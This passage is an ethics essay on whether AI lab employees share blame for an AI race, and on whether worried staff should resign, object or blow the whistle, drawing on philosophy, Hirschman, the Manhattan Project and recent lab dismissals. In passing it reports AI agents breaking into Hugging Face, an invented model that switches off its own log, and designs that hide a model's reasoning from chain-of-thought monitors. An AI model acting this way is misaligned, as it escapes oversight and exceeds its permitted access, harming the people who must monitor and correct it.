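The older chemist shows what someone who accepts the job might become. He admits that he is "not too keen" on the research himself, yet he recruits for it. If every reluctant chemist accepts his argument, the laboratory will fill with people doing work they dislike. There may be too few zealots to replace them if they all leave, but each chemist decides as though a zealot would fill the vacancy.

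### Wrong together

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one press makes, but after a thousand presses they are all in agony. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He applied the same reasoning to two people who shoot a third at the same moment, where neither is excused by the fact that the other's bullet would have killed the victim anyway.

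But Parfit thought being replaceable sometimes matters. In another of his examples, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that lifts them out. One of the four could save ten other people elsewhere, and a fifth person is ready to take her place. If she counted a quarter of the miners as hers, she would stay to "save" 25 people instead of 10. Parfit thinks she should go, because then all 110 survive. An AI researcher could use the same reasoning to justify moving from work that others would do anyway to safety work that nobody else is doing.

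To decide who belongs to the harmful group, Parfit looked for the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Geoffrey Irving thinks agreement among fewer than ten people could slow the AI race. If he is right, Parfit's group might, oddly, consist of only those few leaders. The thousands of engineers who could also have stopped the race by all refusing would not belong to it, because they are a larger group.

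Christopher Kutz would be less willing to excuse these employees. In *Complicity* (2000), he argues that a person who intentionally takes part in a group's act is accountable for the harm the group does, whatever difference she makes. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had not flown. But each intended to do his part, so Kutz holds each accountable for what they did together.

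On this view, an engineer who helps build a model that her company recklessly releases is accountable for taking part in what the company did, even if the lab could have replaced her. The person who might have taken her place is not accountable, because he did not take part. Some employees can still be more accountable than others, since a researcher who designed the dangerous training method was more closely involved than a colleague who kept the computers running.

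Under Kutz's principle, an engineer at OpenAI has much less responsibility for the industry as a whole than for OpenAI. She means to contribute to OpenAI's models and would probably be glad if Google's were worse. The labs create the race by competing with each other, but they aren't working on a shared project. If Google releases a dangerous model, she is not complicit merely because she also works in AI. She might be if she had helped Google, for example by publishing a method she expected Google to misuse.

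### The Sunday driver

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reached a very different conclusion about climate change in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He asked whether it is wrong to take a Sunday drive, just for fun, in a car that uses a lot of petrol. Global warming will happen whether or not he takes the drive, and his drive alone would not cause it. He went through a long list of moral principles and found none that showed the drive to be wrong. In his view, governments have to solve the problem and his duty is to press them to do so, but he may still enjoy his Sunday drive while campaigning for a law against it.

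An AI engineer could say the same about training models while she petitions for a slowdown. Many who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are in that position, and if Sinnott-Armstrong's argument applies to them, they are not hypocrites.

Sinnott-Armstrong's own exception makes the comparison with burning fossil fuels less reassuring for AI engineers. Suppose three people are enough to push a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and five are already pushing. A sixth person's push is neither necessary nor sufficient for the passenger's death, but Sinnott-Armstrong still counts it as a cause, because the person intends harm and because pushing people off cliffs is unusual. An engineer who builds frontier models does not intend harm, but her work is unusual, since perhaps a few thousand people know how to train the most capable models, while billions burn fossil fuels.

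His critics also doubt that the driver contributes nothing. The philosopher John Nolt estimated in 2011 that the average American's lifetime emissions cause serious suffering or death to one or two people. He divided the total harm by the total emissions, much as Glover divides the beans, so anyone who rejects that method will reject the figure. But if the harm can reasonably be divided among all Americans, dividing it among a few thousand engineers would give each a far larger share.

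### What a race changes

An employee's responsibility for AI's harms may mean blame for those harms, a duty to refuse certain work, or a duty to help stop the race. Competition affects each of these differently.

| Kind of responsibility | What it concerns | Effect of a race |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the outcome | Harm that has already happened | Weakens it if competition left her few good options |
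| Duty not to take part | Work she should refuse | Weakens it only if the duty depends on making a difference |
| Duty to help build a brake | Helping to make a general slowdown possible | Strengthens it |

Being in a race does little to excuse people who foresaw the danger. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% could not claim ignorance after a smaller disaster of the kind she feared. She might say that she would have lost the right to live in the country if she had refused the work, which is a better excuse than having a competitor.

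Employees may also have to answer for harm they are not to blame for. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), the philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals should take responsibility for harm done by systems they helped design, even if nobody could have predicted it. A developer might do so by explaining what happened, apologising and helping to repair the damage. Like Cooper and colleagues, Goetze mainly discusses harm that has already happened. Nobody would be left to take responsibility after human extinction, so the duties that apply beforehand matter more for the worst risks.

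The duty not to take part is strongest when the reason to refuse does not depend on what rivals do. An employee should not invent a test result even if a colleague would, because she would be the one lying. It is harder to say whether she should refuse to help train a model. Kutz would ask whether the company's project is wrongful, which might be true of one lab but not of a more careful one, while a strict consequentialist would go back to *p* and *r*.

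Because the race makes individual restraint less effective, employees have a stronger duty to help slow the whole industry. The duty also depends on what each person can do. A chief scientist can propose a common limit on training, while a junior engineer may only be able to keep honest records, talk to colleagues and support a law. Signing a petition takes a minute, so it hardly shows that an employee whose shares gain value from the race has done her part.

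According to Pomona College, Glover's discussion of fairness contrasts a person who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, with one who doesn't vote, which gives nobody else more to do. Campaigning for a slowdown is more like pushing the car, because employees who want a slowdown but leave the work and risk to their colleagues make it harder for them.

### Does responsibility move upward?

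Executives have more control and fewer excuses than engineers. Thompson would not excuse an executive for failing to foresee a particular mistake if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly. For example, an executive who gives testers nine days to assess a new model can expect them to miss something.

Investors are further from the work, but they can ask about safety before they invest. An investor who demands faster growth and never asks how the company will achieve it shares responsibility for the pressure on its staff. Governments can bind every lab in their territory, so they are least able to argue that a domestic competitor would carry on. They can still argue that labs abroad would, which gives them a reason to negotiate with other countries.

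None of this necessarily reduces what the engineer is responsible for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, such as a legal duty to pay compensation. Compensation can be divided, so if ten people owe $1 billion in equal parts and ten more join them, each person's share falls from $100 million to $50 million. But if ten employees knowingly hide a fault, none of them becomes less guilty when the chief executive joins in, though she may be more to blame than they are because she had the power to stop it.

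Even so, Thompson thinks that after a great disaster, the blame that individuals deserve may add up to far less than the harm. He therefore wants organisations to make named people responsible for finding and correcting dangerous structures before the next failure. If they neglect this job, it will be clear whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the disaster. These overseers need to be independent of the organisation and to know it well, which is difficult because the best information often comes from friends inside it. The outside evaluators whom Dario Amodei wants to place in AI labs would have the same problem. With access like an employee's, they would learn a great deal, but they might also become reluctant to embarrass the people they work alongside.

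Thompson also criticises inquiries that avoid blaming individuals. He thinks the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 made its report less useful to later officials by choosing not to do so. An inquiry into an AI accident that blamed only "culture" or "competition" would have the same fault, since the next executive would not learn from it which decisions not to repeat.

An employee without the power to fix a dangerous structure can still tell someone who has it. If the tester in the invented case reports in writing that nobody has explained why the model switches off its log, her manager can no longer say he did not know. The same is true of the chief executive if the manager passes the report up to that level.

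## Should a worried employee leave or stay?

A tester whose written warning fails to delay a launch can keep objecting inside the lab or resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called trying to change an organisation from within *voice* and leaving it *exit*. He was mainly interested in how each affects the other.

### How leaving and objecting affect each other

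A worried employee's objections carry more weight if she might leave. A manager who expects a researcher to stay whatever he decides can listen and do nothing, but if he thinks she will leave, he has to consider how losing her would affect the company. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that AI companies are afraid their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* that skilled AI researchers are so scarce that if a dozen of the best threatened to walk out, their company would want to negotiate. He adds that automated research could begin to make them obsolete as soon as next year, and the threat would then lose its force.

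A threat to quit works only if the manager believes it. He will doubt an engineer who would give up $1.5 million in unvested shares by leaving, and take more notice of one whose shares have vested and who has offers from two rivals.

Dario Amodei describes a milder form of this pressure in an essay that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks her to tell the companies she turned down why. He says those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

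When worried employees leave, opposition inside the lab can weaken because they are no longer there to object. Hirschman noticed this on Nigeria's railways, which kept losing freight to lorries without improving. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, so the railway lost its most determined critics, and public money protected its managers from the lost revenue. Losing scarce researchers would hurt a lab more, but its most worried staff are also the most likely to leave. Suppose three people on a ten-person evaluation team object to rushed launches. If they resign and the lab replaces them with three people who are happy with the pace, the team may approve the next model unanimously, and executives may conclude that it is safer than the last one.

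Staying has its own dangers. In 1968 James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy under President Johnson, described how the administration dealt with officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Colleagues encouraged the best-known doubter, George Ball, to act as devil's advocate. This let Ball feel he had done his duty and the others feel they had heard both sides, while the war continued. Thomson also described an "effectiveness trap", in which officials keep quiet to preserve their influence for a more important argument later.

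Hirschman drew on Thomson's account and added that leaving does not protect the person who leaves from a harm that affects the whole public. An official who resigns still lives with his country's foreign policy, and a researcher who quits a frontier lab would still be exposed to a disaster caused by its AI. She may therefore stay to prevent something worse, and the more dangerous the lab becomes, the stronger that reason will seem. It can be a good reason, but it can also keep her there indefinitely.

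### Why people left

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's risks, according to Fortune (2026). Leaving meant giving up his influence inside the company. People who have left frontier labs since then had more varied reasons.

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, until they reached "a breaking point". He also told the colleagues who stayed that he was counting on them. OpenAI dissolved his team within days. Less than two weeks after resigning, he joined Anthropic, a competitor, to do similar work. His move removed a critic from OpenAI but kept an experienced researcher in the AI race.

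Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had resigned the month before. He wrote on LessWrong that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. He refused to promise never to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on such agreements, OpenAI stopped enforcing them. Refusals like his helped to change that policy, but there is no sign that they affected the company's training schedule. In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to 16. He had left by then and could not count them himself, but a fall close to that size would have left far fewer people to object to the next launch.

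Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he was proud of his work and felt he had achieved what he hoped to there. He feared a "whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma wrote that he had not expected so many people to share his letter and had only wanted to say an honest goodbye before a period of quiet.

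In a September post urging his former colleagues to act, Jacob Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought OpenAI's staff, unlike Anthropic's, had not really absorbed what was at stake. He asked lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Someone could call for different conditions without resigning, so he was asking researchers to speak up at least as much as to quit.

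Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have started to vest. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which is a good answer to the charge that his warning was marketing. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, on the day of Anthropic's flotation in November, that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. This was presumably equity in OpenAI, since none of his Anthropic shares had vested.

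Robert O'Callahan had a simpler reason for resigning from Google: he thought AI was already progressing too fast, and his team at Google DeepMind was designing chips to make it much faster and cheaper. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* as saying that he enjoyed the work and loved his colleagues. Someone who tests models for dangerous faults can argue that she slows the race a little by staying, but someone who designs faster chips would find it hard to make that argument.

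### What did Coxon's exit change?

Coxon's post received more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's nearly identical post in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's letter in its first 48 hours. All three men had resigned from leading labs with a warning, so resigning does not explain why Coxon's post received at least sixteen times as many views as Leike's. Fortune attributes the difference partly to the political climate. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and more than a thousand lab employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

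Coxon's post had its clearest effect on his colleagues, prompting two of them to speak up that week, though both might have done so eventually. Evan Hubinger began his post about the danger of extinction by saying "Jacob is correct here". Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, also replied directly. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and no reliable way to align them.

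Coxon's influence on executives is less certain. He cannot have prompted Jakub Pachocki's essay calling for extreme caution, because Pachocki published it on Sunday 6 September, before Coxon resigned. Nolan dates the resignation to Monday, and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) dates it to Tuesday. A few days after Coxon left, Amodei called for the industry to pace itself, but he may already have been planning to, since Anthropic had proposed a collective slowdown in June. Coxon may have affected when Amodei made the call and how many people listened.

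Lawmakers also became more interested. Nate Soares had arranged to meet one member of Congress, but about six came and asked questions such as how much time was left, according to an interview that Mowshowitz quotes. Some of this interest had earlier causes. Mowshowitz writes that one representative, Greg Casar, was already worried about extinction after reading a book about it, and that the attack on Hugging Face had made lawmakers more receptive before Coxon resigned.

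The pollster David Shor found that the importance voters gave AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Public concern can rise this quickly and fall again before Congress passes a law.

Coxon's resignation may well have made a binding law more likely, but no one has shown that it delayed a particular model. Anthropic had paused some of its training before he left, and its six-week delay in November came almost three months afterward. Employees who hope to repeat his success have heard of him because his post spread. Researchers who resigned unnoticed are a better guide to what usually happens, but nobody has counted them.

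### "Stop unilaterally and raise awareness"

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander published "Against SURA" on LessWrong. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", a view that he thought was becoming too popular among people worried about AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition. It concerns people, companies and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that aligning AI is both vital and difficult. SURA requires three things of them:

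- Companies must stop building powerful AI, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees must quit, whether they work on safety or on making models more capable, and even if their company is morally better than its competitors.
- Countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to keep racing.

Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, so he also wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes Plan C. The most careful companies would race to widen their lead over the others. Just before their AI became dangerously superintelligent, they would pause and use the lead to make it safe. They would release it at the last moment before a less careful company caught up.

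According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks SURA damages Plan C, which needs companies that take alignment seriously. If all the worried employees leave Anthropic, the company may reach the critical moment with a smaller lead and fewer people who know what to do with it. A lab with a four-month lead can pause for up to four months without being overtaken, so if resignations cut that lead to one month, the lab would lose three months of safety work.

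A wave of public resignations makes a global pause more likely but damages Plan C, reducing humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI without a pause. Suppose that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with a pause and a 60% chance without one, and that the chance of a pause is 10%. The overall chance of survival is then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 60% = 63%. The next table uses invented figures to show how much the resignations could reduce the chance of surviving without a pause before they did more harm than good.

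| Chance of surviving without a pause | Resignations raise the chance of a pause from 10% to 15% | Resignations raise it from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.8 percentage points | 8.6 points |
| 20% | 4.1 points | 20 points |

Someone who thinks Plan C is nearly hopeless should therefore accept much more damage to it than someone who thinks it will probably work. Two people who disagree only about how hard alignment is can give a worried employee opposite advice. Mowshowitz is unsure about alignment, and he concedes that Alexander's strongest point is that many of the futures in which humanity survives have no global pause.

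But he doubts the damage is real. He thinks extreme forms of SURA could hurt Plan C, while reasonable ones probably help both plans, though he admits that even the direction of the effect is unclear. If he is right, there is no trade-off. He also thinks people who quit major labs while raising the alarm obviously achieve something. Coxon's case supports this better than Sharma's does.

**The value of worried staff inside.** OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, which they could not have done if they had all resigned in the summer. This is good evidence for staying in a job that involves testing models or making them safe. It gives someone in O'Callahan's position little reason to stay, because colleagues in other jobs can raise the alarm about a model without the chip team's help. SURA, as Alexander defines it, does not distinguish between these jobs. An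 employee could reject SURA and still conclude that she should quit.

Worried employees can also help their lab go faster. Mowshowitz objects that advancing AI's capabilities uses up time that everyone needs for safety. Shaya Zarkesh wrote in a letter in late 2026 that a perceived need to stay ahead had sped up the race. A lab that races to have time for a pause later may therefore have to spend some of that pause making up for the time its racing took from everyone.

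**Whether building it is wrong in itself.** Mowshowitz starts from the view that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue. *Deontologists* hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Mowshowitz says he isn't one, but building superintelligence under present conditions still looks to him like the kind of act they would condemn. Someone who agrees can't use the table above to decide, just as George the chemist couldn't decide by working out who would get the job if he refused it.

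Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith "a sellout" for joining Anthropic. She told the podcast host Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. Her rule is simple, and it guards against the excuses that a large salary encourages. But if everyone had followed it, the staff who recently objected to models from inside would not have been there to do so.

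### Who are the good guys?

Buterin objects that Plan C is the same as a cruder nationalist argument. In both, powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He cites Alexander's own earlier writing on *asymmetric weapons*, which are methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Honest debate is one, because true claims usually have better evidence. Buterin thinks racing to build AI first is like violence, which works equally well for either side, since any company that believes in itself can race.

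Suppose two labs each believe they are the more careful one, and each speeds up its work by three months to get ahead. Neither gains on the other, and dangerous AI arrives three months sooner.

Alexander replied that he favours bargains that benefit everyone. In a passage reprinted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and one among the most safety-minded companies second, though he accepts that those companies might fail to arrange one. These preferences answer the charge that he wants only to win. But the companies in Plan C would still have to race for years before pausing, and an employee who joins one has to trust its executives to stop then.

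Wiblin gives a reason for doubt, saying that Anthropic quietly circulated a draft federal law that would require the government to prove an imminent risk in court before halting a company's training. Each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have taken away states' power to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Wiblin campaigns for stronger oversight and was describing a leaked text, and Amodei has written elsewhere that he opposes broad limits on state laws. Even so, a company that expects to stop itself at the critical moment has less reason to resist letting others stop it.

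Geoffrey Irving, who thinks labs could stop on their own, also rejects the choice that Alexander offers. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he defends a pause that a company starts alone but ends if nobody joins it. The company would stop its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects. It would move researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. The company would lose much less than if it stopped for good, and the pause would give rivals in an assurance game a reason to trust it.

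Irving sees a difficulty with a conditional pause, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and he doubts that companies are good at acting on such evidence. An employee who supports his plan has a reason to stay, because she can press her managers for a trial pause and help design it. She also has something specific to ask for if she threatens to leave.

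### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs faced a similar choice. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos early in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He explained in "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985) that he hoped an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using one. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience before it produced a bomb.

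When Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. They heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so none of them had to ask whether his real reasons applied to them too. He spoke up later, helped found the Pugwash conferences of scientists against nuclear weapons, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

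Rotblat later asked why others had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and many wanted to postpone the moral debate until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have ended when the German threat did, but feared for their careers. He thought the scientists who gave these reasons were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

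Robert Wilson, who led the experimental physics division at Los Alamos, had more doubts than most. Before Germany surrendered, he organised a meeting there on what the atomic bomb would mean for civilisation. As he remembered it, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded the audience that they should finish the bomb so that the new United Nations would begin its work knowing such a weapon existed. In the documentary *The Day After Trinity* (1981), Wilson said he would like to think he might have walked away when Germany was defeated, but he could not remember anyone suggesting it. He said they had worked towards one goal for so long that they carried on as if programmed.

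Wilson's account suggests how staff can keep working after their original reason has gone, without anyone deciding that they should. The rival had dropped out of the race, but the work had momentum and staff found new reasons to finish it. At an AI lab, "we must beat a reckless rival" could become "we must protect our lead" or "we are nearly there".

Rotblat's situation differs from an AI employee's in several ways. Germany's bomb project ended, and Rotblat could learn that it had. Today's labs still have active rivals, so an employee who plans to leave when the competition ends may never leave. The Manhattan Project belonged to one wartime government, which could have ordered it stopped, while AI development is spread across competing companies. The project's scientists worked in secret and could not have posted their reasons to 100 million readers. Unlike many AI employees, they also held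 no shares in their employer. They were building a weapon, whereas many AI researchers expect their work to cure diseases, and a model can cause harm without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon.

Rotblat also knew which fact justified his work, so he could tell when it was no longer true. A tester who stays at her AI lab because it is more careful than its rivals, or because she can delay a bad launch, could likewise write down her reason and what would prove it wrong. She might decide to leave if the lab releases two models over her written objections, or if a year passes in which she cannot name one decision she changed. Giving a copy to a friend outside the industry would help, because the effectiveness trap and her next batch of shares will both tempt her to revise it.

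## What happens to an employee who objects?

A tester who stays at a frontier lab and objects to a launch usually starts with her manager. If he does nothing, she can try the company's hotline, its board, an outside auditor, a government agency and finally the press. With each step, she reaches people who care less about the launch date, but the company can more easily accuse her of mishandling its secrets.

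Most American employers can dismiss staff *at will*, meaning at any time and without giving a reason, unless the real reason is illegal. The legal protection for an employee who objects therefore depends on what she said and whom she told.

### Hotlines and boards

SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to give their safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers internally. The company must update the person who filed the report every month and show the reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A manager can't keep such a report from the directors, but the directors can read it and still let the launch go ahead. Anonymity also offers little protection in a small team. If only three people ran the test that found a fault, their manager can probably guess which of them reported it.

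OpenAI opened an anonymous "integrity hotline" in 2024 and published its policy on raising concerns later that year. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy, or go to the board if the complaint was about that officer. Google and Meta have general helplines that also take complaints about harassment or accounting.

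Public evidence on how staff rate these channels is limited and one-sided, because employees whose reports fixed a problem have little reason to tell a journalist. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, took his worries about OpenAI's security to its board and believes he was fired for it. OpenAI fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

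### Vested shares and the right to warn

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong *non-disparagement* agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing their vested shares. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because she was content or because she had signed.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After Vox published the exit terms, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the clause from its standard paperwork and released most former staff from it. In July 2024, Anthropic admitted that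 some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said former staff were free to raise safety concerns.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

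- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- to create an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
- to let staff criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI had largely met the first demand before the letter appeared. The last demand is much harder for a company to accept because an employee and her employer will often disagree about whether the other channels have failed.

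### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI and wanted to preserve a way to monitor AI models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a *chain of thought*, which people can check for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. A new design, or *architecture*, might let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Such a model could be more capable but harder to monitor.

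*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. In August 2026 Balesni was circulating a proposal that AI companies agree not to build such designs. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Korbak was working with METR and Greenblatt on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Wang had coined the term "pacing".

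On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the same date for the dismissals themselves.

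The three gave their side in posts on X and in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. By their accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in unapproved ways | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules |
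| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety groups | Senior people supported the work, and he removed sensitive details |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked for the access to end, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Korbak wrote that "nothing was put in writing". Balesni called the firings "pretextual", meaning the stated reasons hid the real one. Korbak believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents.

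OpenAI said the three researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a 9 October statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the investigation had found a serious breach that the open letter did not mention. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns.

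### Leak or pretext?

Both sides agree that OpenAI investigated the three and that some of them used Signal, which OpenAI had not approved for such work. OpenAI told the Journal that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has published no evidence that any of the three gave secrets to The Information, and they deny it, as does Greenblatt. The three also say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That makes a deliberate leak less likely, though a careless remark to a friend could still have reached The Information.

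Wang's dismissal is the hardest to explain. She says OpenAI fired her over the email access, but a spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. Korbak and colleagues mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and say nobody put that accusation to them. If that is the undisclosed breach, they have had no chance to respond to it.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that a company may have good legal and ethical reasons not to publish its grounds for firing someone, so OpenAI's silence does not prove it is hiding a bad motive. Nor do the two accounts exclude each other. A company might put up with loose habits for months, then enforce its rules against the people who have become inconvenient. Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier case with the same difficulty. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within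 weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and she would find it almost impossible to prove that the company was retaliating.

The dismissals can frighten colleagues whatever the real reason was. Korbak had criticised OpenAI, talked to auditors and used disappearing messages. A colleague who doesn't know which of these led to his dismissal has to give up all three to feel safe. Not long before he was dismissed, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad to be allowed to say so.

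Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he is in dispute with the company. thezvi noticed that no current OpenAI staff were commenting, but they might keep quiet about a colleague's dismissal even if they thought it was fair.

### Talking to auditors since October

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to write clear rules for staff who work with outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will study its models and safeguards from inside the company.

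These assessors have less contact with staff than Altman's promise of employee-like access suggested. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

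According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. A tester can therefore help Apollo find a problem, but unless OpenAI has approved her in advance, she can't have a substantive talk with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. Wang had already worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

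### What the law protects

An employee who goes to the government has more protection than one who goes to an auditor, but how much depends on where she works.

| Law | Who is covered | What the report has to be about | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier lab employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
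| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A breach of a law or regulation | Government, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| New York labour law | Current and former employees, many contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Much the same as New York | Supervisors, directors, government, courts |
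| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants | A breach of the EU AI Act | The company, public authorities, sometimes the public |
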